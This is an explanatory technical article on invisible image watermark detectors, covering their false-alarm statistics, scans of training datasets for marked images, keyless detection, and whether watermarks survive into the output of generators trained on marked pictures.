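# Using Invisible Watermark Detection to Audit Training Images and to Find Poisoned Samples

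## What does an invisible watermark detector check?

An invisible watermark is a small change to an image that people do not notice but a detector can find. The detector scores an image against a secret key and compares the score with a threshold. Fernandez (2025), in *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI*, traces the word to papermaking in thirteenth-century Italy, where the wires of the mould left a pattern in the sheet that showed against the light. Digital watermarks appeared in the early 1990s to protect against unauthorised copying, and the spread of image generators has revived interest in them.

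In *SynthID-Image*, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) describe the watermark that Google puts on its AI-generated images. They write that labelling AI-generated pictures is now the main reason to build such systems. By October 2025, SynthID had marked more than ten billion images and video frames. A year later, Google opened a detector to the public. Kohli (2026), in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, presented it as a way to check whether content came from Google's AI or its partners' tools. The detector covers the marks of four companies, but a scan that finds no watermark cannot prove that a person made the file, as Rijo (2026) pointed out in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*.

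Invisible watermark detection already works on single files, and people who own images or assemble training data would like to use it for other purposes. A photographer might mark a collection before publishing it and later want to know whether a company trained a model on it. Someone building a dataset might want to find images that an attacker has altered to corrupt the model. Whether a detector can do either task depends on what it measures.

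### Hiding a bit string

In *Where is the Watermark?* (2025), an embedding algorithm takes an original image and a secret key and returns a marked image, and a detection algorithm uses the same key to check any image for the mark. The marked copy should look like the original. Detection should be blind, meaning it works without the original. The mark should also survive common edits, and a mark built to do so is called robust. A fragile mark breaks when someone changes the image, which makes it useful for finding tampering.

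In the most common modern design, the signal is a string of bits, which one neural network embeds and another extracts. The embedder takes an image and a message of, say, 48 bits, and produces a faint pattern of pixel changes to add to the image. The extractor takes an image and produces one number per bit, with a positive number read as 1 and a negative number as 0. Developers train the two networks together and insert random edits between them, such as crops, JPEG compression and brightness changes, so that the extractor learns to read the message from a damaged copy. The training penalises both visible changes and wrongly decoded bits. These aims conflict because a stronger pattern is easier to read but also easier to see.

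The owner fixes one bit string as the key, and the detector counts how many decoded bits match it. Because edits to an image flip a few bits, the detector accepts any count at or above a threshold instead of requiring a perfect match.

Researchers disagree about whether modern detectors have a secret key. Fernandez treats the extractor's weights as the key. Gesny and Giboulot (2026), in *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?*, argue that modern detectors have no proper key, because anyone who obtains the extractor can easily erase marks or copy them onto other images.

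### A worked example with 48 bits

Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *The Stable Signature*, used 48-bit strings to mark the output of an image generator. Suppose their extractor receives an image with no mark. It still returns 48 bits, because it always returns something, and some of them agree with the key by luck. If every decoded bit behaves like a fair coin flip, independent of the rest, the average is 24 matches. Writing M for the number of matches, the chance of at least 41 is

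$$P(M \ge 41)=\sum_{j=41}^{48}\binom{48}{j}\frac{1}{2^{48}}=\frac{87{,}825{,}941}{281{,}474{,}976{,}710{,}656}\approx 3.1\times 10^{-7}$$

The binomial coefficient counts the ways of choosing which j of the 48 bits agree. Of about 281 trillion possible strings, about 88 million agree with the key in at least 41 places, so the chance of a false alarm is about 3.1 in 10 million. At a threshold of 40 the chance would be about 1.7 in a million, so Fernandez and colleagues needed 41 to stay below one in a million. Searching for many keys at once requires a stricter threshold, because an unmarked image could match any of them by chance. With 1,000 keys, the threshold rises to 44.

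The calculation assumes that the bits extracted from an unmarked image are independent and that each is 1 half the time. But the raw extractor's bits were correlated, and one of them averaged 0.95 on unmarked images. To remove the bias and correlation, the developers applied whitening, a linear transformation fitted to unmarked photographs. Afterwards the most biased bit still averaged 0.68, compared with 0.52 in a simulation of fair coin flips.

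Correlation can make a high number of matches much more likely to occur by chance, and the formula does not account for this. Suppose the 48 matches and misses came in 24 pairs, with both members of a pair always matching or missing together. At least 41 matches would then require only 21 matching pairs out of 24. The chance of that is about 1.4 in 10,000, more than 400 times the figure above.

Fernandez and colleagues tested the formula by running the extractor on 1.4 million unmarked photographs and comparing the results with ten random keys. The average false alarm rate followed the prediction closely. Below one in a million, it was slightly lower than predicted, which is an error on the safe side. This is good evidence for the formula, but an average over keys can hide a biased extractor. Whatever string the extractor returns, a random key agrees with each bit with probability exactly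 one half, so the average over many random keys will match the formula even if the extractor is badly biased. A particular key may still do much worse than the average. Averaging over even ten keys partly hides the differences between them, and an owner who relies on a single key needs to know the rate for that key.

The random-bit assumption remains standard, and *CLaW* (2026), a method for marking generated images, uses the same sum to set its threshold. Gowal and colleagues avoid the assumption because they regard simulated error rates at this level as misleading. They measure error rates on large collections of images instead.

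### Adding a secret pattern

Another kind of watermark carries no message. Its key is a list of numbers, one for each pixel value in the image, and the owner adds a faint copy of the key to the image. The detector multiplies each pixel value by the corresponding number in the key and adds up the products, which gives the inner product of the image and the key. *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhu, Yu and Gao, 2025) uses a detector of this kind.

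A small calculation shows why faint changes are enough. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, and a key assigns +1 or −1 to each value at random. The owner raises the values marked +1 by 0.02 and lowers those marked −1 by the same amount, which is about five steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Each change raises the score by 0.02, so together they add 10,000 × 0.02 = 200. The original image also contributes to the score, but its positive and negative terms mostly cancel, leaving a sum with a standard deviation of at most 100. With 40,000 pixel values, the mark would add 800 and the standard deviation would be at most 200. The mark's contribution grows in proportion to the number of pixel values, while the limit on the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number.

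Zhu and colleagues give a guarantee for this. Let q be the number of pixel values that the watermark alters and ε the largest change to any of them. If q is large enough, then with high probability a marked image scores above ¾qε and an unmarked one below ¼qε, so a threshold of ½qε separates them.

The raw inner product has a practical fault, which is that an image with stronger contrast can score higher for no other reason. Gesny and Giboulot therefore extract a list of M features from the image and divide by the length of that list as a vector. The score becomes the cosine of the angle θ between the image's features and the secret direction. If the features of unmarked images point in all directions equally often, the chance of a false alarm has an exact form:

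$$P_{FA}=1-I_{\cos^2\theta}\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\tfrac{M-1}{2}\right)$$

where I is the regularised incomplete beta function, a standard function that most statistical software can compute. The condition about directions does the job that fair coins did for the bit string, and it needs checking in the same way.

The two designs are closely related. If every 0 in the key and the decoded bits is written as −1, their inner product equals matches minus misses, so 41 matches out of 48 give 41 − 7 = 34. Gesny and Giboulot use this to convert bit-string watermarks into yes-or-no tests. They also skip the rounding to 0 and 1, so a bit the extractor reads clearly counts for more than a doubtful one. In both designs, the detector measures how strongly an image aligns with a secret direction and compares that with what chance would produce.

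### Measuring errors

The true positive rate is the share of marked images a detector catches, and the false positive rate is the share of unmarked images it wrongly flags. Raising the threshold lowers both, so the two need to be read together. *The Stable Signature* reports a typical pair of rates. At a false positive rate of one in a billion, calculated with the coin-flip formula, the detector caught 99% of untouched marked images, 84% after a crop that kept a tenth of the picture, and 65% after a combination of cropping, brightening and compression.

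The more images a detector checks, the lower its false positive rate must be. Fernandez notes that a rate of one in a thousand, applied to everything uploaded to Facebook, would produce millions of false detections a day. Many audits of models test far fewer cases and report the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate.

AUROC summarizes a detector's performance over all thresholds in one number. It is the chance that a random marked image scores higher than a random unmarked one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In one experiment by Zhu and colleagues on small images, a pattern over 100 pixel values gave an AUROC of 0.55, one over 500 gave 0.95, and one over 2,000 gave 1.00 after rounding. A high AUROC can hide poor detection at low false positive rates. If 1% of unmarked images score above every marked image and the other 99% score below, the AUROC is 0.99, but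 any threshold with a false positive rate under 1% detects no marked images. Gowal and colleagues, who care about false positive rates far below 1%, found AUROC too insensitive for this reason.

An image's p-value is the chance that an unmarked image would score at least as high. If the coin-flip assumption holds, an image with 41 matches has a p-value of 3.1 in 10 million. This is not the chance that the image is unmarked. Among 10 million unmarked images, a detector that flags images with at least 41 matches would flag about three by chance. If the set also contained only one marked image, most of the flags would be wrong.

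### Access, fine-tuning and poisoning

Black-box access to a model means being able to send it inputs and see its outputs, but not its weights or training data. An outsider who suspects that a commercial model was trained on certain images usually has only this access. The term also applies to detectors. In Gesny and Giboulot's black-box attacks, the attacker could submit images and receive a yes or a no.

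Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples. Fernandez and colleagues fine-tuned the last stage of an image generator on fewer than 500 images, in about a minute on one graphics processor, and its pictures then carried the chosen bit string. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a variant that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added weights. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, a LoRA of rank 8 learns 16,000 numbers instead of a million, because it trains only two tables, of 1,000 by 8 and 8 by 1,000, and adds their product to the original.

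Poisoning means altering training examples to control how a model trained on them behaves. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, a driving system might misread a road sign only when the sign carries a certain pattern. An availability attack makes the trained model perform badly in general. Researchers call images altered for this purpose unlearnable examples, and some owners make them to spoil the data for anyone who trains on it without permission. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, also lists targeted poisoning, which makes a model fail on specific inputs.

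### Three separate questions

An invisible watermark detector checks whether a file contains the watermark. Its users may also want to know whether the mark has passed into a model, or whether somebody has altered the file to do harm, but developers don't build the detector to answer those questions. Gowal and colleagues define the training goal of such a system as accepting marked images and rejecting unmarked ones, both before and after ordinary edits, while keeping the visible change below a limit. That goal doesn't cover harm or models that later train on the images. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) makes a similar distinction by sorting attacks by direction. Removing a watermark turns data into other data, poisoning uses data to affect a model, and attempts to find out what a model trained on use the model to learn about the data.

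Concluding that a mark has passed into a model requires assuming that training leaves a detectable trace of it, a property known as radioactivity. It also requires knowing what the detector returns for models that were not trained on the marked images, and a threshold set on photographs may not apply to generated images. The whitening had been fitted to photographs, and the bit that still averaged 0.68 afterward did so on generated images without a watermark. Fernandez and colleagues took this as a sign that generated images differ from photographs in ways that affect the decoded bits. An auditor who examines a suspect model's pictures therefore needs a reference model, known not to have been trained on the marked images, to see how often the key turns up by chance.

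The detector does not measure whether an image is harmful, since a poisoned image may have no watermark and a harmless image may have one. Detection can help if the poisoner also watermarked the image and shares the key. It might also help if the poisoning damaged an existing watermark, but that watermark would have to break under a subtle malicious change and survive an ordinary one such as JPEG compression. Developers of robust watermarks train their detectors to ignore small changes, and a poisoner's alteration is often no larger.

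## Can a detector find protected images in a dataset that can be inspected?

The most direct way to look for protected images in a training set is to run the detector on its files. This checks the files themselves for the watermark, so the auditor doesn't need to assume anything about what a model learns. The difficulties are the number of files and the processing they went through before being added to the dataset.

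### Running the scan

A scan needs both the files and the key, and different people usually hold them. A developer could run the scan before training and drop the marked images. A regulator with the power to inspect the files, or an expert with access to them in a lawsuit, could run it afterwards. Gowal and colleagues expect developers to run decoders on web content at increasing scale, including while scraping and building training sets. An owner may still prefer to have a neutral expert run the scan, because anyone who holds the extractor can use it to erase marks.

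With the 48-bit watermark, a careful scan would take five steps:

1. The auditor passes some known marked images through the same processing as the dataset and records how many bits survive.
2. The auditor fixes a threshold before looking at any results.
3. For each file, the software resizes the image to the extractor's input size and counts the matches with the key.
4. The auditor sets aside every file that reaches the threshold, notes where it came from and groups copies of the same picture.
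5. The owner compares the flagged pictures with the originals.

Scanning a large dataset takes a manageable amount of computing. At 1,000 images a second, one processor would need 58 days to scan five billion images, and 100 processors would need about 14 hours. Gowal and colleagues suggest running a fast, less robust decoder first and slower ones after it.

### False alarms among five billion images

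At a threshold of 41 matches, the false alarm rate of 3.1 in 10 million is negligible for one photograph, but not for a crawl of five billion:

$$5\times 10^{9}\times 3.12\times 10^{-7}\approx 1{,}560 \text{ false alarms}$$

The table shows how many marked images a stricter threshold would miss if processing flipped each of their bits independently with a probability of one in ten.

| Matches required out of 48 | Expected false alarms in five billion images | Share of marked images caught |
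|---|---|---|
| 41 | 1,560 | 90% |
| 42 | 252 | 80% |
| 43 | 34 | 65% |
| 44 | 3.8 | 47% |
| 45 | 0.3 | 28% |

Suppose the crawl contains 200 marked pictures from one owner. At a threshold of 41, the scan finds about 180 of them but flags about 1,740 files in total, so nine flags in ten are wrong. At 44, it finds only 94 of them, with about four false alarms, so 96% of the flags are right. Chance alone produces about four flags at this threshold, so a single flag would mean little, but 98 are far too many to attribute to chance.

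The total is also informative at the looser threshold. The number of false alarms should vary by about 40 around 1,560, so 180 extra hits would be very unlikely in an unmarked crawl. But if the true false alarm rate were only 12% above the calculated one, unmarked images alone would produce the same total. When one picture matches by chance, most of its copies will match too, so the auditor should count distinct pictures.

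Narrowing the search helps more than raising the threshold. If the auditor scans only 1,000 files that the crawler took from the owner's website, the expected number of false alarms at 41 matches is 0.0003, so even one hit is strong evidence. The owner can also check the flagged pictures by eye, and one person could check 1,560 in a day. An owner who kept the originals might instead search the dataset for similar images, which requires no watermark. The watermark helps show which copy the developer took, for example the one on the owner's website rather than an unmarked copy that a customer had licensed.

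Short messages work poorly for collections of this size. An unmarked image has a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of matching all of a 32-bit key, so a crawl of five billion should contain about one perfect match by chance. A 256-bit message almost removes the trade-off between false alarms and missed images. If the auditor requires 190 matching bits, the coin-flip formula gives fewer than 0.001 expected false alarms in the whole crawl. A marked image with a tenth of its bits flipped would still have about 230 matches.

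*WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 watermarks under 34 kinds of edit and attack and found the same effect of message length. HiDDeN, an early neural watermark with a 30-bit message in this test, was detected 82% of the time at a false positive rate of one in ten, but 1% of the time at one in 100 million, where all 30 bits have to match. Detection fell much less for watermarks with longer messages. These averages include deliberate attempts to remove the watermark, so ordinary processing should reduce detection less.

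These false alarm rates depend on the coin-flip assumption. Abud and colleagues checked it for a 100-bit watermark on 100,000 unmarked photographs. The decoded bits were not perfectly random, but at false positive rates between 1% and 0.01%, the measured detection rates differed only slightly from the predicted ones. This result is reassuring for ordinary use but is weak evidence about rates of one in a billion. Measuring such a rate directly would take several billion unmarked images, about as many as the crawl itself contains. An auditor can partly address this by running the owner's key on files that crawlers collected before the owner marked anything, since every hit among them must be a false alarm.

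### What a data pipeline does to the watermark

Pictures rarely enter a training set exactly as their owners published them. Developers commonly shrink them to a fixed size, crop them and compress them again as JPEG files.

Shrinking alone should do little harm to many recent watermarks. *Pixel Seal* (Souček, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) describes a 256-bit watermark from Meta whose extractor shrinks every image to 256 by 256 pixels before reading it. A pipeline that shrinks images no further than this therefore removes little that the extractor would have used.

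Compression alone is also a minor problem. Souček and colleagues tested nine watermarks on 100 high-resolution photographs, and all nine kept at least 96% of their bits after compression. Results varied much more after geometric edits such as cropping, from 93% for Pixel Seal down to 52%, when guessing would give 50%. The test closest to a rough data pipeline combined a crop to half the area, JPEG compression at quality 40 and a change in brightness. Pixel Seal kept 94% of its bits in that test, and InvisMark, tested as a 94-bit watermark, kept 98%. The other seven kept between 50% and 74%.

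A long message can give strong evidence even when many of its bits are misread. One of those seven, the 256-bit Video Seal 1.0, kept only 70% of its bits after the combined edit, but its typical p-value was still about 1 in 10<sup>17</sup>, which is far stronger evidence than a perfectly read 32-bit message can give.

These photographs were large, and compression damages watermarks more in smaller ones. Abud and colleagues compressed images of different sizes as JPEGs at quality 50 and averaged the results over 24 watermarks. The share of wrong bits was 7% for images of about 2,040 by 1,300 pixels and 20% for images of 299 by 299. Most extractors shrink a large image before reading it, which averages out much of the damage from compression, but small images do not get this benefit. The order of steps in a pipeline may therefore matter, since shrinking a photograph before compressing it would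 damage the watermark roughly as much as compressing a small image.

The developer of an image generator might go further and keep only the numerical codes that the generator's autoencoder computes from each picture. Recovering viewable pictures from those codes would resemble what Abud and colleagues call regeneration, in which a neural network rebuilds the image. Regeneration brought detection of most watermarks added to existing images close to chance, so an auditor who receives codes instead of image files would probably learn little from a scan.

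### Detecting a watermark without its key

A developer who wants to exclude every marked image cannot collect every owner's key. *Finding needles in a haystack* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposed WaterMark Detector (WMD), which works without a key or any examples of the watermark. The user must instead supply a second collection of similar images that they know to be unmarked.

WMD trains a small neural network to give low scores to this reference collection and high scores to the suspect one. Let w be the share of suspect images that carry a watermark. Let R, C and M be the average scores of the reference images, the unmarked suspects and the marked suspects. In a simplified version, training tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

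$$R-\big[(1-w)\,C+w\,M\big]$$

If the reference images closely resemble the unmarked suspects, R equals C and the expression reduces to w(C − M). Training can then make progress only by scoring marked images higher than unmarked ones. This training signal is weak when w is small, and a network trained for long enough will memorise which collection each image came from.

Pan and colleagues made two changes to deal with this. First, they penalised high scores on reference images steeply, so that training concentrated on the highest-scoring reference images, while every suspect image counted about equally. In one test, treating both collections alike gave an AUROC of 0.79, and this change raised it to 0.97. Second, they paused training at intervals, discarded the lowest-scoring suspects and restarted the network from scratch. Each round removes mostly unmarked images, which raises w.

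In the main tests, 5% of 10,000 suspect images carried a watermark. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, WMD reached an AUROC of 0.97 for an older frequency-based watermark, 0.95 for HiDDeN and 0.91 for StegaStamp, which is designed to survive being printed and photographed. Six existing methods for finding visible watermarks, anomalies or backdoors scored between 0.51 and 0.52 on the frequency-based watermark. When the suspect images carried a mixture of watermarks, WMD's scores fell to between 0.70 and 0.91.

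These results are good for a method that has no information about the watermark, but not good enough to justify accusing anyone. At a false positive rate of 10%, WMD caught 94% of the images with the frequency-based mark. In a set of 10,000 images, that gives 469 correct flags and 950 wrong ones. The same false positive rate in a crawl of five billion images would produce about half a billion false alarms.

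The reference collection is the other weak point. When the suspect images came from ImageNet, photographs from COCO, another general collection, worked almost as well as a reference taken from ImageNet. A reference of celebrity faces lowered the AUROC to 0.61. Generated images can replace part of the reference. In the best variant, the AUROC was 0.96 when 40% of the reference was generated, but 0.78 when 60% was.

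WMD is sensitive to reference images because it looks for any systematic difference between the two collections, and a watermark is only one possible difference. Pan and colleagues also ran it on images altered for other reasons. It reached an AUROC of 0.98 or more on two kinds of backdoor poison and 0.90 on one kind of unlearnable example, but only 0.65 on a subtle distortion that owners add to trace the use of their data. A flagged image may therefore be protected, poisoned or merely unusual.

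A later method needs no reference collection. In *AWPD*, Ao, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether a network trained on known watermarks could recognise an unfamiliar one in a single image. They built a set of 190,000 images covering nine watermarks, trained on eight and tested on the ninth, and repeated this for each. Their network amplifies fine detail, where most watermarks leave traces, before later layers can blur it. On test sets in which half the images were watermarked, it classified 98.5% of images correctly for HiDDeN, 91.5% for StegaStamp and 89.4% for SynthID. For two older techniques that change pixel values directly, accuracy was only 59%, where guessing gives 50%.

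The SynthID figure needs some caution because all the marked examples came from one Google image generator, so the network may have learned to recognise that generator's style. Ao and colleagues also list Google's Gemini 3 as a source of their generated pictures, and any Gemini pictures in the unmarked set would already have carried Google's watermark. If exactly half of each test set was marked, three of the nine accuracies are slightly too low to match their F1 scores, a second measure of the same classifications. The results support the idea that different watermarks share detectable traces, but the exact percentages are less certain.

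Neither method identifies the owner, because both only sort images into marked and unmarked, without reading a message or comparing it with a key. This limitation matters more as companies mark more generated images. Pan and colleagues estimated that about 5% of new images would be AI-generated and potentially watermarked, so many flagged images in a recent crawl could come from image generators rather than from photographers protecting their work. A developer can still use keyless detection to leave out doubtful files, but an owner needs the key to show that a particular collection is in the dataset.

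### From the folder to the model

Even a definite match shows only that a marked file is in the dataset. Developers usually collect more images than they train on. They discard small or low-quality pictures, remove duplicates and hold some images back for testing. To show that a model trained on a file, the auditor also needs records of which files the training run read.

A scan that finds no watermarks is also hard to interpret. The developer may have deleted the files after training or handed over an incomplete copy. A single processing step may also have destroyed the watermark in every file, so the auditor should first check whether known marked images keep their watermarks through the same pipeline.

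Most outsiders never see the training dataset. At best they have black-box access to the finished model, so a file detector can scan only the model's output.

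## Does an ordinary watermark survive training and appear in generated images?

Scanning a generator's output can reveal protected training images only if the watermark survives training. An image watermark is radioactive if the detector still finds it in new pictures from a generator trained on marked ones. Researchers first applied the term to classifiers, then extended the idea to text. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, found that a language model trained on a watermarked model's output keeps weak but detectable traces of the mark. Some image watermarks pass almost intact from one generator to another, but several of the best-known ones disappear.

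### Why surviving edits is not enough

A robust detector can still detect a watermark after an edit such as JPEG compression, because the edit leaves most of the picture intact. A generator, however, normally doesn't store its training pictures. It learns regularities from them and produces new pictures from random noise, so the watermark has to be one of the regularities it learns in order to appear in those new pictures.

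Diffusion models, a common type of image generator, show why this is difficult. During training, software mixes each image x with random noise ε:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here α<sub>t</sub> falls from 1 to 0 as the noise increases. The network predicts the noise from the noisy image, and training minimises the squared error. To generate an image, the trained model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

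When the noise is heavy, many training images could have produced the same noisy image. The prediction with the smallest expected squared error then corresponds to an average of those images. Suppose 100 equally likely images each contain a pattern that moves every pixel value up or down by 0.02. Their average contains the pattern at full strength if all 100 share it, but if each image has its own random pattern, the patterns mostly cancel and leave a shift of about 0.002 per pixel.

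Watermarks that hide a bit string usually fall between these two cases. The message is the same in every picture, but the embedder adapts the pixel changes to each one. The generator would have to learn how the changes depend on the picture, which is harder than learning one fixed pattern, especially from few examples.

Latent diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, add another obstacle. They use an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses a picture into a small grid of numbers and then rebuilds it. Stable Diffusion reduces a 512-by-512-pixel colour picture from 786,432 numbers to 16,384. The diffusion model trains only on the compressed version, so it cannot learn any detail that the encoder discards.

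### Early results

The first evidence for images came from generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of generator in which one network makes pictures and a second tries to tell them from real ones. In *Artificial Fingerprinting for Generative Models*, Yu, Skripniuk and colleagues (2020) put the same 100-bit message into every training picture and trained several GANs from scratch. Their decoder read 93% to 99% of the bits correctly in the generated pictures. Even the lowest result is strong evidence that the watermark survived training, because an unmarked picture would match 75 or more of the 100 bits only about three times in 10 million.

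Two older tools, which hide data by altering the frequency coefficients of a JPEG file, had accuracies of 51% and 53%, about the same as guessing. Yu and colleagues suggested that GANs pick up common low-level patterns, including marks made by neural networks, but not these hand-designed changes.

Yu and colleagues could mark the whole training set because they wanted to help developers recognise pictures from their own models. An outside owner's pictures are usually a small part of the set. In *Copyright Protection and Accountability of Generative AI*, Zhong, Chang and colleagues (2023) tested the same fingerprints on more GANs and found that models which generate pictures from scratch learned the mark early in training, whatever share of the images carried it. Models that turn one picture into another, such as a horse into a zebra, were harder to mark, although Yu and colleagues had reported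 99% for one of them. Zhong and colleagues concluded that existing methods did not protect training sets adequately.

Ditria and Drummond (2023), in *Hey That's Mine! Imperceptible Watermarks are Preserved in Diffusion Generated Outputs*, tested diffusion models and marked only part of the data. They argued that a model might be unable to learn a watermark from a small group of images if it varied between them, so they added the same faint pattern to every image in the group. In one experiment they marked every picture in one class of CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photographs in 100 classes, which amounted to 1% of the data. They then generated 12,800 pictures and compared the chosen pattern with 127 unused ones. The link between the pattern and its class had a p-value below one in a million. With a pattern less than half as strong, the p-value rose to 0.19, which is no evidence of a mark.

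Unmarked pictures of the same subject also weakened the signal. When Ditria and Drummond marked only a fifth of the airplanes in CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten classes, the p-value was about 5 in 100,000. The trace was much fainter than in the other experiment, even though the marked pictures made up 2% of the data, twice the share. This fits the averaging argument, because an average over all airplanes would contain the pattern at about a fifth of its strength. If a photographer's marked cat pictures entered a collection with millions of other cat pictures, the pattern would be diluted much more.

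In a third experiment, they watermarked every portrait of someone wearing glasses in a collection of celebrity portraits. The decoder found the watermark in all but one of the generated faces that a classifier identified as wearing glasses. These results are encouraging, but the models worked directly on pixels, at 128 by 128 or smaller, and had no autoencoder that could remove the watermark.

### Training one generator on another's pictures

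Meintz, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) tested larger models, including Stable Diffusion 2.1, in *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models*. They produced watermarked pictures with one generator, trained a second on them and looked for the watermark in the second generator's pictures. They assumed that the owner had only black-box access to the second generator and no longer had the pictures used to train it.

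They tested four existing watermarks:

- Stable Signature, the 48-bit mark of Fernandez and colleagues, comes from a fine-tuned decoder in the first generator.
- Tree-Ring hides a pattern in the frequencies of the random noise from which a picture starts. Its detector runs generation backwards to estimate that noise.
- PRC chooses the starting noise with a pseudorandom error-correcting code.
- Recipe, from *A Recipe for Watermarking Diffusion Models* (2023), puts a bit string into the first generator's training images.

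They also designed a fifth, WIAR, for autoregressive image models, which build a picture from a sequence of discrete codes called tokens. VAR and RAR are two families of these models. The table shows true positive rates at a 1% false positive rate, so random guessing would score 1%.

| Watermark | First model | Second model | Detected in first model's pictures | Detected in second model's pictures |
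|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | Pixel diffusion | Pixel diffusion | 82.5% | 82.2% |
| Tree-Ring | Latent diffusion | Pixel diffusion | 100% | 80.4% |
| Stable Signature | Latent diffusion | Latent diffusion | 100% | 1% |
| PRC | Latent diffusion | Latent diffusion | 100% | 1% |
| Tree-Ring | Latent diffusion | Latent diffusion | 100% | 1% |
| Recipe | Latent diffusion | None | 0.3% | – |
| WIAR | VAR | VAR | 94–97% | 36–38% |
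| WIAR | RAR | RAR | 90–94% | 29–36% |

None of the existing watermarks passed from one latent diffusion model to another. *Are Watermarks for Diffusion Models Radioactive?* (Dubiński, Meintz and colleagues, 2025), an earlier workshop paper by some of the same researchers, reached the same conclusion.

Meintz and colleagues found that the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1 removed the Recipe mark before the diffusion model could learn it. The other three marks survived the autoencoder perfectly but still failed to transfer to generated images, so they must have been lost later. The researchers attribute this loss to the adding and removing of noise during training on the compressed images.

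The comparison between pixel and latent models isn't entirely even, because the researchers trained the pixel models from scratch but fine-tuned a Stable Diffusion model that had already learned from other pictures. They also tried to force the watermark to transfer by fine-tuning on one marked picture 800 times. Detection stayed at about 1% in latent diffusion models but reached 100% in autoregressive models carrying WIAR. Too little exposure is therefore a less likely explanation for the low detection rate, but the test doesn't show that training on compressed images removes every kind of watermark.

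### How the autoregressive watermark works

WIAR adapts a method for marking text. Before each generation step, a secret rule divides the possible tokens into green and red groups based on the tokens already chosen. In these experiments, a quarter of the tokens were green. The software slightly raises the scores of green tokens, so the model chooses them more often.

To check a picture, the detector converts it back into tokens and counts the green ones. With G green tokens out of T, and a share γ of green tokens in the list, the test score is

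$$z=\frac{G-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

A VAR picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 680 tokens. An unmarked one should have about 170 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 11. A picture with 216 green tokens would be just over 4 standard deviations above that, which should happen by chance in about three of every 100,000 unmarked pictures.

Detecting a watermark is harder in images than in text because converting an image back into tokens doesn't recover the original sequence exactly. For RAR models, only about 65% of the tokens matched. The watermark also depends on the tokens themselves, so it passed between models of different sizes in the same family but not between VAR and RAR, which use different encoders. It didn't pass to latent diffusion models either.

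A detection rate of about 30% can be enough for an audit because the auditor can generate many pictures. At a 1% false positive rate, 100 pictures from an unmarked model should produce about one flag, and the chance of ten or more is less than 1 in 10 million. A model that had learned WIAR would produce about 30 flags. These figures assume that the pictures are independent and that the auditor has confirmed the 1% rate on a reference model.

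A rate near 1% also cannot rule out a faint trace, because pooling more pictures might reveal one. If training raised the rate from 1% to 2%, the difference would be easy to miss in 100 pictures. In 5,000 pictures, it would mean about 100 flags instead of the 50 expected at 1%, which has a standard deviation of about 7. *Watermark Degradation Across Model Iterations* (2026) pooled weak signals in this way and followed watermarks through several generations of models. One watermark remained highly detectable even when marked pictures made up 1% of the training data, while others degraded severely and eventually disappeared.

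### Watermarks that reach latent diffusion models

Two later watermarks did pass into latent diffusion models. *BitMark for Infinity* (Kerner, Meintz and colleagues, 2025) marks the output of Infinity, an autoregressive generator that predicts the individual bits of each token. The method resembles WIAR but favours certain short sequences of bits instead of whole tokens. Converting an Infinity image back into tokens recovered 77% of the bits but only about 2% of the whole tokens, so a watermark made of bits loses much less.

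Kerner and colleagues fully fine-tuned two models on 1,000 marked pictures. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector found the mark in 99.7% of the pictures generated by a second Infinity model and 98.9% of those generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1. According to them, the mark transfers because it makes small changes to all parts of a picture, from broad features to fine detail, and a model trained on marked pictures learns some of these changes.

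The other watermark marks pictures from diffusion models. Kociszewski, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2026), in *SERUM*, drew one random noise pattern A, normalised it, and mixed it into the starting noise η of every picture:

$$\eta'=\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\eta+\sqrt{\alpha}\,A$$

They set α to 0.5. The starting noise for any two marked pictures then has a correlation of about 0.5, whereas for two ordinary pictures it is typically within 0.01 of zero. The pattern can slightly change the shapes or perspective in the finished picture, so marked pictures may share features that another model can learn.

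Kociszewski and colleagues fine-tuned other models on 5,000 watermarked images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and measured detection at a 1% false positive rate. The detector flagged 52.30% of the images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 after LoRA fine-tuning and 77.12% after full fine-tuning. It flagged 96.76% of the images from SANA, another diffusion model, after full fine-tuning.

These rates don't depend on training the models until they memorise individual pictures. For Stable Diffusion, Kociszewski and colleagues used the version with the lowest error on unseen pictures. In full fine-tuning, that version had been trained for about five passes over the marked set. The LoRA version had been trained for about 31 passes and still retained less of the mark.

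Tree-Ring also puts a fixed pattern into the starting noise, so sharing one pattern cannot be the whole explanation. SERUM spreads its pattern through all of the noise, and the pattern accounts for half of the noise's variance. The detectors also differ. Tree-Ring's detector estimates the starting noise, but the second model starts from ordinary noise and can pass on only what it has learned about finished pictures. SERUM's detector is a small neural network that detects the pattern's effects in the compressed version of a finished picture. This probably helps SERUM, although Tree-Ring's success with a pixel model shows that estimating the noise can sometimes work. No experiment has separated the effect of the pattern from that of the detector.

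The SERUM results would be stronger with a reference model, meaning a Stable Diffusion or SANA model fine-tuned on similar unmarked data. Kociszewski and colleagues set the threshold on unmarked images that didn't come from such a model, so the 1% false-positive rate may not hold for images it generates. In a separate test, the detector flagged at most 0.24% of real photographs, which is reassuring but doesn't establish the rate for SANA.

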